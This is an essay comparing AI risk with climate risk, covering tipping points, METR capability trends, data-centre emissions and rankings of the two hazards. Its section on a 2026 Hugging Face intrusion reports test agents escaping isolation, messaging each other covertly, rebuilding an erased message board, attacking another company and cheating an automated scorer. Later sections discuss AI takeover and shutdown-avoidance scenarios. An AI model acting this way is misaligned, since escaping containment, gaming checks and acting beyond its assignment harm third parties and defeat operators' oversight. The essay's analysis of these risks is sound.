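| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1–2) | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1–3) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2–6) | 100 years (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C (1.4–8) | 50 years (15–300) |

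These ranges are very wide. The highest estimate for Greenland is almost four times the lowest. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, much less uncertainty than that made cooperation collapse.

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by the University of Exeter, concluded that coral reefs had already passed their threshold, which it put at about 1.2 °C of warming. Some reef scientists disagree. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland accepts that reefs are declining, but thinks corals may adapt and some reefs could survive 2 °C.

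Most of these changes would add at most a few tenths of a degree to the global average temperature, so warming would stay nearly proportional to emissions. They would have a larger effect on how much damage a given amount of warming does. The clearest example is a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards. According to the IPCC, this would shift the tropical rain belt south, weaken the African and Asian monsoons, and dry out Europe. Billions of people eat crops that depend on those rains.

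In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) extrapolated from sea-surface temperatures and estimated that the collapse would come between 2025 and 2095. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker et al., 2025) found that the circulation weakened but survived in all 34 climate models it examined. The 2023 dates are weak evidence about timing because the study inferred the state of the current from surface temperatures. But the climate models could share a flaw that makes the current too stable in them.

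### Fat tails and worst cases

Feedbacks also make very high warming more likely than very low warming. By itself, a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea. If each degree of warming brings another *f* degrees in this way, and those bring more in turn, the total is:

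1.2 °C / (1 − *f*)

When the feedback factor *f* is 0.6, doubling CO₂ causes a total of 3 °C of warming, which is the IPCC's best estimate. If *f* is really 0.4, the total is 2 °C, but if it is 0.8, the total is 6 °C. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker explained in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007) that underestimating *f* throws off the total much more than overestimating it by the same amount.

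The result can be a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes are much more likely than a bell curve implies. Suppose the best estimate of warming is 3 °C, with a 5% chance of more than 4.5 °C. The chance of more than 9 °C is less than one in ten billion under a bell curve, but one in 160 under a fat tail where the chance of exceeding a given amount of warming falls by a factor of eight each time that amount doubles.

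The economist Martin Weitzman examined the consequences in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If every doubling of warming in this example makes the damage at least eight times worse, the average loss has no upper limit, because rarer and rarer disasters each add at least as much to the average as the more common ones. A comparison of costs and benefits then depends almost entirely on disasters that nobody has observed.

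William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that this happens only in the special case where people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin and society can't learn and change course in time. Research since 2009 has also made the most extreme cases seem less likely, though it doesn't exclude them. Weitzman drew on studies that suggested a 5% chance that doubled carbon dioxide would bring more than 7 °C of warming. By 2021 the IPCC had put the top of its 90% range at 5 °C.

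Weitzman listed runaway computer systems as one of a few other hazards to which his argument about climate change might apply. If it does apply to AI, we cannot use it to judge whether AI or climate change is worse, because the average loss would be unlimited for both.

*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argued that researchers had neglected the worst climate outcomes, including the chance that warming contributes to worldwide collapse or human extinction. The paper noted that about 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature exceeds 29 °C. With high emissions and rapid population growth, about 2 billion could by 2070, some of them in fragile states or countries with nuclear weapons.

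In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie answered that researchers already relied too much on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues replied that warming of 3 °C or more was possible without such emissions, and that a catastrophe might not require extreme warming.

Burgess and colleagues have the stronger argument on emissions, since most estimates put warming under current policies below 3 °C. But catastrophe could also result from strong feedbacks or from a society that copes badly with moderate warming, and their criticism addresses neither.

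### How fast AI is improving

AI has no measure as simple as tonnes of carbon dioxide. The best known is the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026 the longest horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR said it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

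The horizon has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to 1,024 hours in two years, or about six months of full-time work. At the average rate between 2019 and 2025, one doubling every seven months, it would reach only 172 hours, or about a month. Small differences in an exponential growth rate soon lead to very different forecasts. The IPCC's range for the warming from carbon dioxide over the same two years would be only about 0.03 °C wide.

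Some tenfold increases in the horizon are also much easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it hardly affects the more recent growth, because difficulty rises steadily with length for tasks over 30 minutes.

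Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many AI tests into an index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The steady rise suggests that METR's choice of tasks did not create the trend. However, a point on the index, unlike a degree of warming, does not correspond to anything outside the tests.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models' results were uneven. They kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models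 were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam similarly criticizes forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI in real projects, where models manage much shorter tasks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

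### Progress that speeds itself up

METR did get access to data inside Anthropic, and its findings suggest the opposite. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Readers can't verify much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The estimate also relies on tasks with easily checked answers, so it could exaggerate progress in real work, as Naam would expect.

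If AI helps to build better AI, progress leads to further progress, much as warming leads to further warming. Suppose each unit of progress produces another *f* units, and each of those produces *f* more. If *f* is 0.5, each addition is half the last, and one unit eventually becomes two. If *f* is 1 or more, progress continues until something else limits it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. This is the idea behind an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors.

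The climate's *f* is well below 1, largely because a hotter planet radiates more heat into space. Nobody has found a comparable law for AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson thought that better AI software might speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating, but the data behind such estimates are sparse. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

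### Why capability does not convert into harm

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the global temperature whoever emits it, but the harm from an AI model depends on who has it, how its training has shaped its behaviour, and how well people defend what it might attack. Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would therefore not predict the damage. A model that succeeds half the time would be useless for running a power station, where one mistake could cause a blackout. But a criminal using it to break into a company's network needs only one success, and ten independent attempts would give a 99.9% chance of at least one (1 − 0.5¹⁰). The company might also use the same model to find the weakness first and repair it.

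*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on world politics, puts more weight on what the hazards have in common. It distinguishes a "small" world of risks that people can calculate from a "large" world of deep uncertainty, and places both hazards in the large one. People are part of the systems they are changing, and their reactions alter the outcome. Predicting AI poses an additional difficulty, because anyone who could fully describe a future invention could already make it.

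This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of either hazard's effect on societies. But the hazards themselves differ in predictability more than this suggests. The chapter quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who says she knows which physical laws each air molecule must obey but has nothing similar for human beings. Climate forecasts become unreliable mainly where they depend on people, whereas AI forecasts are uncertain even before people react, because no known law determines what the next model will be able to do.

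### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the most serious known case of AI agents acting without authorisation, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the test but meant to keep each agent isolated. Some found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet.

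In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied around 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

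The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could pass by cheating. Many had impossible tasks. Some wrote that attacking another company was outside their assignment, then took part in the attack. But according to Greenblatt's own summary of the investigation (2026), the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records and admitted that it was often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how good the company's safeguards had been.

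OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives some causes of the incident. A training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents gained nothing by the attack. Most already had the answer they needed, and they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include.

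In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards and built a poor enclosure, then described the result in a way that advertised the power of its models. She thinks legislators should require independent audits and incident reports and impose liability for harm to others, but fears they will respond with emergency shutdown powers instead. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says that models pursue their goals by any available means unless developers train them otherwise, and that competition gives a company little reason to add safety controls its rivals lack.

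Klonick wrote four weeks before the investigators published their findings. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined in. Training that rewards cheating helps to explain that, and better containment would not change how the agents were trained. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also expect that stronger security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. One of the investigators goes further in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, giving a personal opinion that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The evidence shows agents going to great lengths for a test score, which is very different from trying to take power.

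The incident was also only partly a loss of control. The agents acted against their operators' wishes, but OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. That took until 19 July, eight days after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed unauthorised messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the messages were.

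### A hazard that works around its controls

OpenAI's repairs after that earlier incident happened to erase a message board that agents used during training. Within days, agents in the new round of tests created another. This shows how a system that searches for ways to reach a goal will also tend to find gaps in the barriers around it. It was not a fair test of a countermeasure, however, because OpenAI had not designed the repairs to stop the messages.

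People sometimes undermine climate policy, for example by moving a factory to a country with weaker rules, but carbon dioxide itself does not change its behavior in response to policy. Measures against pollution can have side effects, such as the extra warming from cleaner air, but these are predictable. The IPCC expects cuts in methane to offset part of that warming.

AI resembles bacteria more closely than it resembles the climate. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, if developers penalise only the cheating they detect in a model, training may favour cheating that they miss. But developers can directly change how a model is trained, while nobody has such control over wild bacteria, and cutting off a model's power stops it unless it has already copied itself elsewhere.

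### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

How closely AI risk resembles climate change also depends on the type of AI catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken societies until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

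Arguments for a decisive catastrophe usually start from the claims that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that many different goals would give it the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might shut it down or because it can use the atoms in their bodies. Some of the agents at OpenAI showed a mild form of this tendency to acquire resources when they stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and information that might be useful to the group.

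This kind of catastrophe has little in common with climate change. Warming does visible damage for decades before the worst arrives, so people can learn from the early damage, even if they respond too slowly. A decisive AI catastrophe might come without warning, or after a warning that experts interpret in opposite ways, as they did after July. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's contrast between climate change and nuclear weapons, which appeared suddenly after a scientific breakthrough and remained in the hands of a few powerful actors. The decisive scenario is closer to nuclear weapons in both respects.

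Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative catastrophe to greenhouse gas emissions, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation on its own, but each makes the others harder to repair. For instance, a society that has lost trust in its officials will cope badly with a long blackout.

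This closely resembles climate change. The harm comes from the choices of many people, none of whom does much damage alone. It may also build up unnoticed until a society nears a threshold that nobody can locate, and the final trigger could be an event that a healthier society would have survived.

But harms from AI, such as forged videos and lost jobs, cannot be added into one total as tonnes of carbon dioxide can. Some may fade or cancel out, and Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process allows for partial recoveries. Evidence of a build-up is also limited so far. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of AI's effect on opinions had disappeared within ten months, and the job losses that economists have found are mostly among young workers in a few occupations. Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how gradual harms could combine, but it gives little reason to think that they are already combining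 on a dangerous scale.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe another slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one that would not need a shock at the end. They argue that economies, states and cultures have mostly served people because they needed people. Rulers depend on taxpayers and soldiers, and firms depend on workers and customers. If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, rulers and firms lose a reason to look after them.

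People might eventually be unable to change the direction of their own societies, even if every AI system does what its operator asks. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that uses AI, and a government that insists on human analysts falls behind its rivals, so each decision to replace people makes sense to whoever makes it. Economic power then shifts towards the owners of AI, or towards firms that AI systems largely run, and these owners and firms can buy political influence to remove the remaining protections.

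This is a collective action problem like the one that sustains emissions, and the early steps are just as attractive as cheap fuel once was. The claim that people lose influence when others no longer need their work is less certain. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet they have secure incomes and considerable political power because they own property and vote. If everyone had a share in the profits of AI and a reliable AI adviser to warn them when their interests were at risk, people might keep control without working.

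Kulveit and colleagues could reply that laws protect pensioners, and that a state still needs workers and soldiers to uphold those laws. Nobody has seen whether property rights and elections would survive in a country where hardly anyone's work mattered. Their argument is most convincing for countries where few people own shares and the courts are already weak. It is less convincing for a democracy that secures people's income and votes before AI takes over most work.

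### What people could undo

If the world stopped emitting carbon dioxide tomorrow, most of the warming would remain for centuries. The IPCC expects temperatures to fall gradually if people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit, but it expects sea level rise to take several centuries to millennia to reverse, even with very large removals.

Removal on that scale is far beyond present technology. By the 0.45 °C rule, cooling the planet by 0.1 °C would require removing about 220 billion tonnes of CO2. According to the Global Carbon Project, new methods such as machines that filter the air remove less than about 2 million tonnes a year, the amount fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. At that rate, 0.1 °C of cooling would take around 100,000 years. New forests remove much more, but deforestation still releases more than they absorb.

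AI is much easier to reverse at present. A company can withdraw a model within hours, and after the intrusion OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible. But this works only while the company has the only copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. OpenAI expects that other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of those that attacked Hugging Face. Even if every copy of a model disappeared, people would still know how to build another.

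Dependence on AI could make shutting it down impractical long before it became technically impossible. A bank that replaced its programmers with AI five years ago can switch the system off, but it may have nobody left who understands the software that handles its customers' money. Countries face the same difficulty with fossil fuels. They could close their oil wells next week, but they still need the oil to run their lorries and heat their homes.

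## How AI and climate change affect each other

The risks from AI and climate change affect each other. Power stations burn coal and gas to supply the computers that run AI, while AI could also help cut emissions elsewhere. A country struggling with floods may be easier to attack with AI, and governments competing over AI may cooperate less on the climate. A ranking that lists the two hazards separately leaves out any harm that occurs only when they combine.

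### The electricity AI uses

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of world demand. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA) by Spencer and Singh (2026), projected that they would use 950 TWh by 2030, or about 3% of demand. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published that November, projected about 1,000 TWh by 2030 and attributed about three-quarters of the growth to centres designed for AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

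In 2025 the IEA estimated that generating this electricity released 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. Global emissions in 2024 were 41.6 billion tonnes, so the share from data centres was:

0.18 / 41.6 = 0.43%

The IEA now expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). If they start from 180 million tonnes, they will reach about 306 million, or 0.7% of the global total projected for 2026. Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use because the supply becomes cleaner on average, though this varies by region. By 2030, gas is likely to provide around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and coal nearly half for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables are likely to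 provide about 70%.

These figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films and store email, so AI's share is smaller. But they leave out emissions from making the chips and constructing the buildings.

At 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, 306 million tonnes a year would warm the planet by a little over a thousandth of a degree per decade. But any growing source makes it harder to bring net emissions to zero. The increase in data-centre emissions by 2030 would nearly equal the entire fall in fossil fuel emissions expected in 2026, roughly 150 million tonnes.

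The effect is also concentrated in a few countries. Data centres account for about a tenth of growth in world electricity demand to 2030 but about half of the growth in the United States this decade, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) attributes a recent rise in American coal use to expensive gas and the Trump administration's efforts to keep old coal plants open for data centres.

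### The emissions AI might avoid

Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated in *Green and intelligent* (2025) that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They counted all greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Their estimate covers three sectors that together produce nearly half of the world's emissions:

| Sector | How AI would help | Possible cut in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
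|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grids make better use of wind and solar power | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Substitutes for animal protein become cheaper and tastier | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | Electric vehicles improve and more people share journeys | 0.5–0.6 |

Stern and colleagues assumed that people would adopt low-carbon products faster once AI had made them cheaper or better. Almost all of the uncertainty in their estimate of the total emissions saved comes from meat and dairy, because it is hard to predict how many people will change what they eat. They estimated that AI and data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions, and their lowest estimate of the savings was twice the top of that range.

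The IEA's own *Energy and AI* report (2025) gave a lower estimate, calculating that wide use of existing AI applications could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. That is still four times the 350 million tonnes that Spencer and Singh expect data centres to emit that year. But the IEA warned that nothing was yet pushing companies to use AI that widely, and that the total effect could be marginal without the right conditions.

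Both estimates describe what AI could do if people used it in certain ways, and are not forecasts. Many energy companies lack staff with the digital skills this requires, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that companies are building AI infrastructure much faster than they are adopting the tools that could cut emissions. It is also hard to know which savings would have happened without AI. Solar panels, for instance, were already getting much cheaper before today's AI models existed.

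The rebound effect may also cancel some of the savings, because people do more of an activity when greater efficiency makes it cheaper. If AI cuts the fuel a delivery firm needs for each trip by 20%, and the lower cost leads to 15% more trips, fuel use falls to 0.8 × 1.15 = 0.92 of its old level, a saving of 8% instead of 20%. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) treats this as one of the main ways AI could increase environmental harm. AI's own electricity use follows a similar pattern. According to Spencer and Singh, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least 90% a year, yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025. This is partly because people have begun to use AI for video and for long tasks that need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

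If AI speeds up economic growth, people will use more energy. Spencer and Singh estimate that this could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. They put the possible energy savings from well-documented uses of AI at about 3% of final consumption, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. Oil and gas companies also use AI to find and extract more fuel. The estimated savings from better grids and cars don't account for this.

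The emissions from data centres are more certain than the savings from AI, because companies are already building the data centres. AI could cut emissions by several times more than data centres add, but that depends on governments giving people a reason to use it this way, for example by charging for emissions.

### Electricity bills as a political issue

A large data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a local grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds half a billion kilowatt-hours of demand. If the grid has spare capacity, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 6.7 cents. If the grid needs new lines and power stations that cost another $80 million a year, it rises to 12 cents. But if the data centre pays the $80 million itself, other customers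 are no worse off.

Both outcomes have happened in the United States. Ryan Wiser and colleagues found in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025) that prices between 2019 and 2024 tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. But costs jumped in PJM, a grid that serves all or part of 13 states and includes the world's largest cluster of data centres, in Virginia. Keeping enough power stations available cost $14.7 billion in the auction for 2025/26, up from $2.2 billion. Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent monitor, attributed $9.3 billion of the total to existing and expected data centres.

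In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity prices with Democrats who had campaigned against higher bills and criticised the cost of supplying data centres. Bills had also risen because a new nuclear plant went far over budget, so the result does not show how much of the anger was about AI.

Regulators are trying to make data centres pay more of the costs they cause. From January 2027, Virginia will put very large users in a separate price class, with minimum charges and fees for leaving early. Several technology companies have made a non-binding promise to the US government to limit the effect on other customers' bills. Data centres could also avoid much of the cost by using less power when the grid is under most strain. Spencer and Singh report that if new data centres could do this for 0.1 to 1% of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours,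 existing electricity systems would have room for all the data centres expected by 2035.

So far this dispute has led to protests and election defeats, and there is no evidence that it has led to armed conflict. It could help or hinder climate policy. Residents may stop a data centre that would have run on gas, or a government worried about electricity bills may keep an old coal plant open.

### A weakened country as a target

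Suppose that in an ordinary year a country has a 1% chance of a political crisis caused by an AI-assisted attack or disinformation campaign. In a year of severe floods or drought the chance is 5%, because officials are busy and people are frightened. If one year in five is that bad, the average chance is:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018, or 1.8%

Without the floods and droughts, the risk would be 1% instead of 1.8%. An analyst who treats all of it as AI risk will miss that better flood defences could prevent almost half, while one who counts only crises that either hazard could cause alone will leave out the extra 0.8 percentage points.

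These numbers are invented, and researchers have hardly begun to measure how the two risks combine. But some of the links have occurred separately. After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in September 2024, false rumours spread that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, was withholding aid and seizing land. FEMA paused some door-to-door work in North Carolina because of reported threats, and police arrested an armed man who had threatened relief workers. AI-generated pictures of the disaster also circulated, including one of a crying girl with a puppy, but people had made up most of the harmful rumours without AI. The case is good evidence that disinformation can disrupt disaster relief, but it does little to show that AI makes this worse.

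Extreme weather could delay recovery from a cyberattack. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. They would have needed longer if floods had blocked the roads. Spencer and Singh expect AI to make attacks on energy systems easier and more powerful, but no known attack has used AI to exploit a climate disaster.

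Heat can also disable computers directly. When temperatures in London reached 40 °C in July 2022, both data centres of the Guy's and St Thomas' hospital group failed, and staff had to use paper records for weeks. AI played no part in this failure, but a hospital that relied on AI for diagnosis or staffing would have lost those services as well.

### Rivalry over AI and climate cooperation

Governments that fear a rival will gain a decisive lead in AI could become less willing to cooperate on emissions. They may refuse to limit the electricity available to their own developers, or stop trusting the rival's promises on any subject. Some evidence supports the first effect. In April 2025, Donald Trump signed an order to support the American coal industry, in which he directed officials to look for places where coal power could supply AI data centres. His administration has often cited the need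 to beat China to justify building power stations faster. But Trump supported coal before the AI boom, so AI may have given him an argument for a policy he already wanted.

Evidence for the second effect comes from a dispute over Taiwan. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. The talks resumed about three months later. Rivalry over security can therefore interrupt climate diplomacy, but nobody has shown that competition over AI has done so.

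Competition can also increase investment in clean energy. According to Spencer and Singh, technology companies signed about 40% of corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Their agreements to buy electricity from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts that year, although the first of these reactors will probably not operate until around 2030. Turkey, which runs the UN climate negotiations in November 2026, has proposed a pledge on how countries power and use AI. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Climate Week Talks Balance Hope For Clean Energy Against Uncertainty Over AI* (2026) reported that Turkey had given no further details.

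### Does one worry displace another?

Some climate campaigners fear that AI is taking attention away from fossil fuels. At New York Climate Week in September 2026, Jennifer Morgan, a former head of Greenpeace, said that in some ways people at climate talks now vilified AI more than the fossil fuel industry, which "has always been good at deflection", as KSL reported. Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, said that data centres should not be the only focus, because fossil fuels are the source of the crisis. Data centres cause less than 1% of global emissions, according to the IEA, which supports his point. But the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, attacked AI for raising both pollution and energy costs. Morgan also said that a nearby data centre gets the attention of people who worry less about climate change.

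These complaints were about AI's electricity use and who deserves the blame. They are not evidence that warnings about human extinction from AI make people care less about the climate. That claim depends on the idea that people have only so much concern to divide between dangers, which psychologists call a finite pool of worry.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of whether a new threat makes people worry less about climate change. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that concern about climate change had hardly fallen. Matthew Sisco and colleagues used surveys from China, Italy and the United States, as well as Twitter posts, in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023).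 They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

Some researchers had raised a related concern, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about the catastrophic risks.

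Hoes and Gilardi compared two worries about AI and did not ask about climate change. A frightening headline could make people more suspicious of AI in general and so keep both worries high, but that suspicion would give them no reason to keep thinking about climate change. The participants also read only a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, whereas the campaigners are worried about years of news coverage.

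An experiment on individual worry also cannot show how institutions divide limited time and money. A citizen can fear AI and climate change equally, but a parliament that spends a week debating one cannot spend that week on the other. Sisco and colleagues' result suggests that competition for institutional resources is more likely than competition for worry, though nobody has yet tested whether AI and climate change compete in this way.

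## Why analysts rank one above the other

Governments have limited time and money to divide between AI and climate change, and analysts give them contradictory advice about which is worse. Few of these analysts dispute the temperature record. They disagree partly about what AI can do, but also about what to count as harm, how far ahead to look, and how much to trust an estimate of something that has never happened.

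### Arguments for putting AI first

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He soon told Reuters that climate change was a huge risk but that AI "might end up being more urgent", as Daniel (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. He reasoned that people know how to deal with climate change ("just stop burning carbon"), whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

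The remedy for AI risk is just as easy to state, which is to stop building more capable systems. But Hinton called even a six-month pause "utterly unrealistic", and pointed out that China would carry on if the United States stopped. He judged the climate remedy by whether it would work, but the AI remedy by whether anyone would adopt it. Climate change also looks hard to solve if the test is adoption, since emissions are still close to their peak. However, countries can replace coal with solar power, whereas very capable AI has no proven safe substitute.

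The best-known numerical ranking comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which in his usage includes a permanent dictatorship, at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change over the next hundred years. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI estimate were three times too high and the climate estimate three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as likely to cause one (1 in 30 against 3 in 1,000). The order would reverse only if the two errors combined exceeded a factor of 100.

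Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered. The IPCC had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. Both changes made extreme warming less likely, and he thought most of the existential risk came from extreme warming.

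Some developments in AI had made him less worried and others more. Language models learn a great deal about human values from what people write, and they do not automatically pursue goals, unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about in 2020. But the largest technology companies had begun to race one another. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, he described how further training had since led language models to pursue goals and sometimes to deceive people. In September 2026 he still considered AI the greater danger to humanity's survival, as he told Chico Harlan of the New York Times for an article that The Star reprinted as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026).

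Others give much higher figures for AI. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction over the next decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. These figures and Ord's measure different things. Christiano's estimate is compatible with a much lower estimate of extinction, because it assumes almost no caution and people might survive a takeover.

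### How much climate change adds indirectly

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, also ranks AI well above climate change. Its article *Climate change* describes warming as hundreds of times less likely to cause extinction directly than some other hazards, such as catastrophic pandemics. The group considers the indirect risk larger than the direct one, because warming could worsen other problems, such as conflict between great powers.

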